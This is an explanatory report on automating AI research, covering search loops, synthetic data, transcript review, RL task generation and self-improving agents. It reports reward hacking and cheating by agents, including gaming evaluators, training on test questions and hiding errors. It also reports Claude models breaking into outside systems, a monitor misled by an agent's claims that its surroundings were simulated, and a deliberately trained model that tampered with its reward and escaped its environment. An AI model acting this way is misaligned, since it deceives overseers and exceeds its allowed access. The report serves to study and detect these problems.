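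Amazon's team responded with a third agent that intervenes only when progress stalls. At one point it told the main agent that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. Over the next three experiments, the share of customers whose next purchase was among the system's six suggestions rose from 5.48 to 5.98 percent. It later peaked at 6.90 percent, compared with 3.79 percent for a version that engineers had spent four weeks tuning by hand. Chandran and colleagues credit much of this improvement to the added agents. But they added the agents one at a time, so later versions also benefited from what earlier ones had learned.

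### Mistaking luck for progress

A search can also appear to make progress when it hasn't. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so running the same program twice gives slightly different losses. The more changes an agent tests, the more likely it is that a useless one scores well by chance.

Suppose the current program has an average loss of 3.280, which we know accurately from many runs, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.002. An agent tests 100 changes once each. Three of them lower the average loss by 0.004, and the other 97 have no effect. The agent keeps any change that scores below 3.276.

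A useless change passes only if chance puts its measured loss at least two standard deviations below its average, which happens about 2.3 percent of the time. On average, about 2.2 of the 97 useless changes will pass. The three good changes have an average loss of exactly 3.276, so each has a 50 percent chance of passing, and about 1.5 will pass on average. Most of the changes the agent keeps are therefore useless. The luckiest useless change will typically seem to lower the loss by about 0.005, which is more than any of the good changes really does. If the loop keeps only the best score, later changes have to beat that one, so the agent may reject real improvements.

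Retesting the survivors and averaging eight new runs for each reduces the variation from 0.002 to about 0.0007. The useless changes then average around 3.280 and the good ones stay near 3.276, so a cutoff halfway between them separates the two almost perfectly. This takes about 30 extra runs, and it can't recover the good changes that failed the first test.

This happened in METR's speedrun test. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR reran their final programs, neither was faster than the starting code. Amazon's team likewise retested its best book model on purchases from 11 dates. The peak of 6.90 percent came from the best date, and the average was 6.18 percent. That reduces the gain over the hand-tuned version from 1.82x to a still substantial 1.63x.

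Stronger models seem to handle noise better. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if it held up over eight runs with fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. It also gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. The agents measured the noise themselves in 62 of about 100 agent runs, and these were concentrated among the best results. The stronger models also tested borderline changes with three runs before deciding whether to do eight.

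### Improving the score without improving the model

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is meant to test. The crudest form is to change the evaluator or print a false score, so the loop keeps the evaluator out of the agent's reach. In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect let models choose how many runs counted toward the statistical test. Some models exploited this, and the company then fixed the number at eight.

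Separate scoring doesn't stop an agent from fitting its program too closely to the test. In METR's speedrun test, Opus 4.8 made training stop at the first check where the loss touched the target. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The speedrun's maintainer would have rejected both changes as brittle. The maintainer judged about 70 percent of the two models' ideas good enough to merge, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which would be less useful for other models. One exception was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one".

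Sometimes the measure is flawed. Amazon's book-sorting agent had to make the books within each group more similar. It did this by creating more and more groups, until many of the smallest contained a single book. The team then limited the number of levels and added measures of genre and group size. In 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three criteria at once, and it never flagged that they might be incompatible. The team concluded that they were, and designed a step outside the model to handle the conflict.

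## Analyzing and producing data at large scale

Language models can read and write far more text than people can. This is useful in AI research, which depends on huge amounts of text: the documents models learn from, the records experiments produce, and the tasks companies give models during reinforcement learning.

### Filtering and rewriting training data

Web pages make up much of the text for pretraining, and their quality varies widely. A model can grade them so that researchers can keep only the best. For FineWeb, a public collection of web text, a classifier trained on judgments by Meta's Llama 3 70B model scores each page from 0 to 5 for educational quality.

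*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of data by training small models on them. The researchers trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens (word fragments) and tested it on 12 benchmarks. Training on FineWeb pages graded 4 or 5 gave an average score of 11.82 out of 100, compared with 8.83 for pages graded 0 or 1. The best existing dataset they tested, a filtered web collection called DCLM, gave 13.77.

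Rewriting can make even low-quality pages useful. The score rose from 11.82 to 12.99 when rewritten low-quality pages replaced half of the high-quality text.

They then used this method to build a large dataset called FinePhrase. A small model, SmolLM2, rewrote pages from FineWeb as math problems, FAQs, tables or tutorials. This produced 1.35 billion documents with 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, or six days on 100 GPUs. Tables were the best format, scoring 17.18 when mixed half and half with good web text.

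Some of that gain probably comes from practice with the test format. Each table came with a question and an answer, and the largest improvement was on questions about a passage. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the table format did worse than DCLM.

The 1.35 billion documents were too many to proofread, so the team judged the data by testing models trained on it. Scores rose by about 5 points, while repeating some training runs with different random seeds changed them by at most about 0.5. The team also searched the data for leaked benchmark questions and found slightly fewer than in the original web text.

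Niklaus and colleagues would have chosen a worse generator if they had judged the documents themselves instead of the models trained on them. Models trained on SmolLM2's data performed better than those trained on data from Alibaba's Qwen 3, even though SmolLM2's documents were less complete. In a sample of 1,000 math rewrites from each, only 68 percent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution, while all of Qwen 3's had both a problem and a solution. The researchers blame "template collapse" in Qwen 3's output, where 7,619 of 10,000 documents in a larger sample began with the same word. That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting.

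Generated text can narrow the data in this way even when each document looks fine. In the same experiments, mixing in original web text helped with all four formats, raising the tutorial score from 12.32 to 14.30. In *It's All Training* (2026), however, a 600-million-parameter model trained only on a synthetic dataset called SYNTH beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 11 to 17 points. Niklaus and colleagues had also tested a dataset called SYNTH, but it scored only 10.03, well below DCLM. The two tests used different models and question formats, and Wikipedia repeated 17 times is a weaker baseline than the best filtered web text. For now, mixing synthetic and original text looks safer than training on synthetic text alone.

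A language model can generate useful training data without being stronger than the model trained on it. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) showed that a model could improve its own pretraining with text it generated from a fixed set of human documents.

### How much past progress came from data

In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an experiment that compared the gains from better data with those from better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one public dataset and one public recipe, including the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while UltraFineWeb is much larger and more carefully filtered.

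They trained a model on each of the 49 combinations. Pretraining loss isn't a fair measure for comparing models trained on different datasets, so they compared scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They also trained models at several compute budgets to see how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score.

At the largest budget, the data improvements gave a compute multiplier of 12x and the recipe improvements gave 3.7x. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44x. The measured combined gain was 1.57x per year, or about 15x over six years, so the two overlapped substantially.

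Even the largest runs were tiny, using 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly a fifteenth of what each of Niklaus and colleagues' small models needed. Data quality may matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text as well. Some recipe changes mainly keep large training runs stable and bring little benefit to small ones. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks, since different data would do best on a coding test.

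Still, the result matches what others already suspected. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, but warns that changing some assumptions could shift estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

If that's right, automating data work could be very valuable. Much of it is already a search loop in which researchers change the filter, train a small model, and check the score. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that automated researchers could have tested many of the historical improvements this way. But the experiment mostly covered better selection from the same web data, and the gains from selection are limited. It didn't test whether synthetic data can keep the improvement going.

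### Reading research records

Experiments also produce far more records than anyone can read, including training logs, evaluation results and transcripts of what agents wrote, what they ran and the output they received. OpenAI's agents increasingly monitor training runs in progress. Models can also search finished records for faults that a score would hide. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents, describes a serious bug in one agent's software that was discovered only when a model read the logs after the evaluation.

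The largest documented search of this kind followed four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In September 2026, Anthropic described how it searched for further cases in 481 million transcripts from evaluations, reinforcement learning and other internal work. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent ten minutes on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 750 years to review them all.

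The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is a useful check, but four are too few to estimate how many the search might miss. In an earlier search in July, Anthropic relied on an agent to find transcripts where internet access was possible, and scanned about 141,000. In August, staff discovered that the agent had overlooked a set of such transcripts, which contained the fourth incident.

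A model may also be misled by the text it analyzes. One of Anthropic's monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the most serious incident because the agent kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the agent's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably language models detect benchmark flaws by reading transcripts. It compared the judgments of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human judgments on four kinds of flaw.

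| Flaw | GPT-5.4: flaws found | GPT-5.4: flags correct | Sonnet 4.6: flaws found | Sonnet 4.6: flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

The models found real problems. For example, one task told an agent to run three programs and report the labels in the final graph, but the agent just read the labels from the plotting code, where they were already written. Many false flags came from missing context. GPT-5.4, for instance, reported missing software as a fault in a benchmark where installing the software was part of the task. The human reviewers could see the models' output while grading, which may have inflated their agreement with the models.

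False flags become hard to manage at scale. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 11 percent of transcripts that had no broken tools. At that rate, a search of 9.2 million transcripts would produce about a million false alarms for people to check.

### Writing tasks and graders for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks, each with a way to score the result. Models can write both, but many of their first attempts are broken. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6 percent of the tasks in model-written web environments were possible to complete. Automated checks and repairs raised that share to 90.7 percent within three rounds, and agents learned more from the repaired versions.

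*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report for two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes its process in detail. The company's coding tasks come from public code changes, employees' requests, detailed specifications and features of existing programs. Agents also expand some tasks into longer ones. When a code change has no clear description, a model writes one without revealing the solution.

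Each task then goes through several checks:

- **Repeated tests.** If there is a known solution, the tests for the missing feature must fail without it and pass with it, with the same result in eight reruns.
- **Trial attempts.** A coding agent tries the task four times. Another agent reads all four attempts and decides for itself which are correct. If it rejects a solution that passed, the tests may be too weak. If it accepts one that failed, they may be too strict.
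- **Attempts to cheat.** A separate agent looks for ways to hack the reward, such as finding a leftover copy of the solution. Xiaomi fixes what it finds and repeats the search until the agent finds nothing more.

During training, a model also grades the quality of solutions that pass. If two of four attempts pass, the average reward is 0.5. Reinforcement learning subtracts this average from each reward, so each passing attempt gets a learning signal of +0.5 and each failing one gets −0.5. If the grader gives one passing solution full weight and the other half weight, their signals become about +0.67 and +0.33. Their total stays the same, but the model being trained learns more from the better solution.

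Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million, including about $330,000 (12.7 percent) for grading. The model's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. This gain comes from the whole training run, so it doesn't show how much the model-written tasks contributed. A smaller comparison gives more direct evidence that the grader helped. Models trained without it wrote longer and longer answers and more often hid errors to get past the tests.

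Automated checks can't always distinguish hard tasks from broken ones. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes 555 machine-learning research tasks that models wrote and verified without human help. GPT-5 found no valid solution to 13 percent of them in up to 256 attempts per task. These may include impossible tasks as well as excellent training tasks for a stronger model.

Human reviewers also miss problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. The company froze changes for about a month in April and flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which is an easy mistake if most warnings are false.

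### How a grader's flaws reach the next model

A model in training can learn whatever its grader rewards by mistake. After Anthropic added a reward for honesty to the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model learned to add too many disclaimers. It also began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove these habits.

The effects can spread well beyond the original tasks. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 of its real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward and broke out of its test environment to attack other systems. Anthropic chose these environments because they were flawed, so the result shows what bad graders can cause, not what usually happens.

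### From a pattern to a cause

Reading millions of transcripts can show how common a behavior is without showing what causes it. After the break-ins, Anthropic wanted to know why Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, had explained away evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic's classifiers found milder forms of this biased reasoning in 2 to 3 percent of the model's training episodes. The rate fell during training, which suggests that training didn't consistently reward the behavior, but Anthropic found no single cause.

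In one experiment, the company returned to a saved copy from the middle of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training with more tasks that reward respecting limits, such as impossible tasks where the right response is to stop. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the saved copy averaged about 5.2. The retrained copy reached 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the added tasks help, but it doesn't establish what caused the problem, and testing each possible cause would take another training run.

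## AI systems that train or modify other AI systems

The search loops described earlier improve a training program but don't change the agent running the search. An agent can also modify AI systems. It can edit the program around a language model, often called the harness, which includes the prompts, tools, memory and strategy for choosing what to try next. It can also train a model, which changes the model's weights.

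Editing a harness takes less compute than training a model, and people can read the edits. The edits also persist across tasks. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* identifies this as the point where improvements start to accumulate.

### A test for recursion

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines self-improvement as recursive if the system keeps its changes and uses the revised version in later rounds of improvement. But the revised system may be no better at making improvements than the old one. A useful test should therefore also require that the changes help the next round produce better results or use fewer resources.

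Suppose an agent spends a week rewriting its own memory system and then scores ten points higher on a coding benchmark. The score alone can't establish recursion, which requires the new agent to be better at making further improvements. To test for this, researchers could give the old and new agents the same code and budget, and let each carry out the next week of improvements. The new agent passes if it achieves a larger gain, or the same gain for less money.

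### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

The system starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes.

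After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects, up from 20 percent for the original agent. The agents had learned, for example, to edit a few lines of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

In a control run where the original agent did all the editing, the best agent reached 39 percent, so ordinary search accounts for about 19 of the 30 points gained, and letting improved agents do the editing accounts for about 11. When improved agents did the editing, 51.3 percent of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent in the control. On Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, the full system reached 38 percent and the control 28 percent. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably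 doesn't explain the whole gap.

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore passes both parts of the test, at least on a small scale. But it couldn't edit the rules for keeping and choosing agents, and its gains didn't always carry over to other models. When the agents were run with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 percent of tasks, compared with 19 percent for the original agent. A similar change of model on Polyglot left the evolved agent only about one percentage point ahead of the original.

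Later systems address other weaknesses. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, chooses agents by how well their descendants perform. This measure is closer than an agent's own score to what the second part of the test requires. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) identifies the fixed benchmark as another limit, because progress stalls once an agent has learned everything the benchmark can measure. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is meant to avoid this by improving the evaluators along with the agents.

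### AIDE²: rewriting a research agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine worked on software problems. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents, applied the idea to one such agent. Their system is called AIDE² ("AIDE-squared").

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a working program, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. It drafts new solutions, repairs broken ones and refines promising ones. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the research agent's code and the grades of earlier versions, then proposes a rewrite. The system grades the rewritten agent on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, solving contest-style optimization problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents. If the average grade is the best so far, the outer agent edits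 that version next.

The research agent sees only a public score for its solutions, while its grade comes from private data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score but not on the private one.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two more complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

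Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. ALE-Bench has contest-style optimization problems, MLE-Bench has machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench has research codebases. The WeatherBench 2 task was to improve a physics-based weather model, which was unlike anything the system had selected for. Higher scores are better on all four.

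| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| After rewrite 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| After rewrite 85 (final) | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

The gains over the starting agent clearly carried over to new tasks, but the comparison with human work is less clear. The final agent is far ahead of the production agent on ALE-Bench, but its lead on MLE-Bench is small and the two are effectively tied on FML-Bench. The weather result comes from one task with three runs. On ALE-Bench, the production agent didn't beat the starting agent, so its two years of development apparently did little for that kind of problem. The eight days of automated work also built on human work, because the starting agent was a simplified version of an earlier Weco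 agent and the production agent did all the rewriting.

The accepted rewrites are sensible engineering. The starting agent always built on its best solution, while the final one divides its attempts among five strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on the current best solution. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for new attempts. Another rule was supposed to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but the team replayed the test runs and found that the rule had never changed a choice.

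Reward hacking also fell, although the grade didn't measure it. The team had agents speed up GPU kernels and then used them in real training. At first, 55 percent of the 38 cases lost most of their apparent speedup or crashed. This fell to 32 percent with the final agent. The production agent's rate was 39 percent, or about three more cases than the final agent's.

A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, the small Gemini 3 Flash with the final harness scored 1858, while Claude Fable 5 with the original harness scored 1796 on the same budget. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 scored about the same with either harness.

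AIDE² passes the first part of the recursion test because each accepted rewrite stayed in the code. The eight-day run showed that automated search can find a better research agent, but it didn't test the second part, because the improved agent never did any of the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They used the agent from rewrite 47 as the outer agent in three runs and the production agent in three others, with 50 steps per run and the same research agent to improve. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the rewrite-47 agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The rewrite-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, which would count as more efficient improvement if it held up. But the results varied too much between runs, and the team calls the test inconclusive, so AIDE² hasn't shown that the improved agent is better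 at improving research agents.

### Post-training a small model on a budget

Neither of these systems changes a model's weights. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do the training that follows pretraining. An agent gets a model that has only been pretrained, one benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agent has to find its own data and write its own training code. It may not train on test questions, change the evaluator or submit a different model. A full evaluation takes 28 runs, one for each combination of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and seven benchmarks.

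In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma 3 4B better at coding. Claude started training on 203,178 examples, but the job timed out after more than five hours. With under four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, and it later trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3 percent.

Some agents cheated, for example by training on test questions or downloading a model that someone else had already tuned. If the benchmark's AI judge detects cheating, the run gets the untrained model's score.

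An agent working from a plain command line can easily lose track of files or format its data incorrectly. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools and written rules, based on human experience, for preparing data, training, evaluating the result, and keeping a log to plan the next attempt. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 23.2 to 26.9, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1 to 19.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 7.5-point gain is more convincing than GPT-5.4's 3.7-point gain, which may be partly luck, since Rank and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs with GPT-5.4.

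The tools mainly prevented mistakes. Without the evaluation tool, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6 to 22.8 percent. Even with all the tools, only 7 of the 111 trained models sent for evaluation produced an improvement that the agent kept.

As in the search loops, agents tend to stay with the first method they choose. To counter this, *TrainExplorer* (2026) has an agent list possible methods from a library of more than 300 papers and then change one part of the training process at a time. The agent changed its data source or training objective from one run to the next 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for Claude Code using the same language model, GLM-5.2. It also produced better models, as these PostTrainBench averages show.

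| Who or what did the training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 |
| Nobody (base models shown worked examples) | 18.1 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 |
| AutoTrainess with GPT-5.4 | 26.9 |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.2 | 31.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| The models' developers | 51.1 |

The rise from 23 to 39 within a year is large, but the low starting point makes the gains look bigger. Base models often lose points for formatting their answers incorrectly, and a few worked examples more than double their score without any training. The comparison with the developers is also uneven, because they can use thousands of GPU-hours but have to produce one general-purpose model, while an agent trains a separate model for each benchmark. This helps explain how an agent got Gemma to 89 percent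 on a tool-use benchmark where Google's own version scored 67 percent.

None of these experiments passes the recursion test. The small models keep their new weights but never train anything themselves. They probably couldn't, since Yu and colleagues got poor results even with a 35-billion-parameter model as the agent. Most of what AutoTrainess adds also comes from tools and rules that people wrote.

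### Training a model to propose better experiments

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose better experiments. The model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, takes a description of a small language model and the results of earlier experiments on it, then proposes a change to the small model's architecture, optimizer or training objective. Reinforcement learning could reward Qwen for how much each change lowers the loss, but this would require tens of thousands of proposals, and testing each one means training a model from scratch.

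The team therefore had a second model, GPT-6 Sol, predict the outcomes:

1. The team runs 100 real experiments and puts the results in GPT-6 Sol's prompt.
2. The proposer writes eight proposals for the same situation, and GPT-6 Sol predicts how much each would lower the loss.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the proposer more likely to write proposals like those with above-average predictions.
4. Three times during training, the team runs some of the highest-rated proposals for real, 100 in total, and adds the results to the prompt.

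The fourth step is needed because the proposer learns to write whatever GPT-6 Sol overrates. When the team left the prompt unchanged, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72 percent of the time at first, but only 37 percent by the end of a longer training run, which is worse than chance. When the team added new results to the prompt, the final figure was 61 percent. For example, GPT-6 Sol favored a harmful change to how much text a model called NanoChat processes between weight updates. This change grew from about 30 to 79 percent of the proposals for NanoChat without new results, but fell to 8 percent with them.

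The team then tested proposals for models with sizes or training budgets that the proposer hadn't trained on. Some of these models were ordinary language models, and others were diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The table gives the average reduction in loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models. Negative numbers mean the proposals made the models worse.

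| Proposer | Ordinary models | Harmful proposals (ordinary models) | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% | −4.2 |
| Same, with 300 real results in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% | 2.0 |
| Same, with 300 real results in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on predictions | 17.1 | 39% | 7.1 |

A mid-sized open model thus beat a much stronger one at choosing experiments. But about four fifths of the total gain came from one family of models, Qwen3, which made up only 12 of the 60 test cases for ordinary models. Without Qwen3, the trained proposer's average falls to 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, its proposals were slightly harmful on average. Still, the proposer had learned more than facts about particular models. When the team removed Qwen3 from training, it averaged 53.7 on that family,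 against 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with past results.

This comes closer to recursion than PostTrainBench does, because the improvement persists in the weights of the model that proposes experiments, so its later proposals are better. But the proposer improves other models, not itself, and those models don't propose anything. To pass the test, it would have to find a change that makes its successor a better proposer, which Lin and colleagues didn't try.

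### What it costs to check a candidate

In all these experiments, checking an idea costs much more than having it.

| Experiment | What one check involves | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Up to 200 coding tasks | About two weeks for 80 candidates |
| AIDE² | Research projects in three fields | Eight days for 99 candidates |
| PostTrainBench | Ten hours of training on one GPU | Up to $30, plus model use |
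| Lin and colleagues, real experiment | Training a small model from scratch | About $200 |
| Lin and colleagues, prediction | One request to GPT-6 Sol | About 4 cents |

Lin and colleagues ran 200 real experiments, which took 2,758 GPU-hours at $14.21 per GPU-hour. Predictions for roughly 25,000 proposals cost about $860. They estimate that testing every proposal would have cost over $16 million, assuming 45 GPU-hours per test. Their own experiments averaged 14, which would bring the total closer to $5 million. Based on their accounts, the whole project cost about $56,000, including reinforcement learning.

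Other teams save money in simpler ways. Zhang and colleagues tested each new agent on 10 tasks, tested those that passed on another 50, and used the full 200 only for the most promising. AIDE² runs its research agents on a cheap model and uses an expensive one only to propose rewrites. Cheaper checks are less reliable, though, and if a useless rewrite passes by luck, every later rewrite builds on it.

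Testing for recursion takes far more work than checking one candidate, because each version of the improving agent has to go through a series of improvements several times. The AIDE² ignition test used six runs of 50 steps each and still did not distinguish the two agents.

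## Interpreting results and choosing the next experiment

When every check takes GPU-hours, an agent can't test everything, so it has to work out why it got a result and choose the experiment it will learn the most from. A search loop can make considerable progress by keeping whatever scores best, but most research also requires explaining the score.

### Four explanations for a lower loss

Suppose an agent trains a small model with a new learning-rate schedule and gets a loss of 3.270, compared with 3.280 for the old one. The new schedule may be better, but four other explanations also fit these numbers.

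| Explanation | Check | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Luck: the new run had favorable random seeds | Run both schedules several times with different seeds | The average gap disappears |
| A bug: the new code also trains on slightly more text | Run the old schedule in the new code | The old schedule also reaches about 3.270 |
| Another cause: the new schedule also peaks at a higher learning rate | Raise the old schedule's peak to match | The old schedule also reaches about 3.270 |
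| A short-run effect: the new schedule lowers the learning rate sooner, which helps at first but slows later learning | Train both models four times as long | The gap shrinks or reverses |

An experiment can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. Running the new schedule ten more times would test for luck, but it wouldn't separate the other three explanations, which all predict losses near 3.270. Running the old schedule in the new code is a better first step because it checks for a bug in one run, and a bug would make every other comparison meaningless until it is fixed. The longer training runs use the most compute, so they should wait until the other checks have failed to explain the gap.

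The effects of two changes are harder to separate when one depends on the other. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly at the start of training, might leave the loss unchanged at 3.280. A higher peak learning rate alone might make training unstable and raise the loss to 3.295, while the two together lower it to 3.270. An agent that tests each change alone would reject both. It has to compare the combination with the warm-up alone to measure what the higher peak contributes.

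*DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into a research agent. Before running experiments, the agent writes down what each part of a method should achieve and which other parts it needs. It then tests the method with and without each part, keeping everything that part depends on. If a part only enables another, the agent checks that it does so, without requiring it to improve the score by itself.

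On 36 optimization tasks, DAGLoop averaged 0.646 out of 1, compared with 0.583 for a standard agent using the same language model. DAGLoop scored higher on 19 tasks, tied on 7 and scored lower on 10. Its average uses one selected result per task, which may explain part of its lead.

### Testing judgment apart from coding

An agent with good judgment can still fail because it writes bad code. To test judgment separately from coding skill, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had each model describe its experiments in words. A fixed coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then ran them and reported the results. The eight tasks included selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models, with up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU. Human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

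Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill as a compute multiplier, so a model that reaches the expert's score in half the GPU-hours gets 2x. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3x (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, so newer models have improved mainly by reaching a good result sooner, and less by finishing with a better one.

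The models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest humans measured the variation between runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while humans typically made one change at a time. Agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun handled noise better, but the rules there required repeated runs.

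TasteVal's tasks also have a clear score, which researchers often lack. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to build their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, though with only four tasks the drop isn't statistically significant. The human baseline came from experts who could see their scores, so 0.54x probably understates how the model compares with people in the same position.

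Predicting a result accurately can make the experiment unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. The simplest baseline is to guess that the score will be the same as in the last experiment. The best models' error is about halfway between that baseline's error and the minimum that random variation allows.

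### Anthropic's next-step test

To test judgment, Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its own researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments where the researcher went in a direction that led the session off course before it got back on track.

Each model saw only the work from before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. The best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, won 51 percent of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

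Anthropic chose moments where the human could have done better, so a model that wins 64 percent of these comparisons doesn't necessarily have better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the human's next step was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

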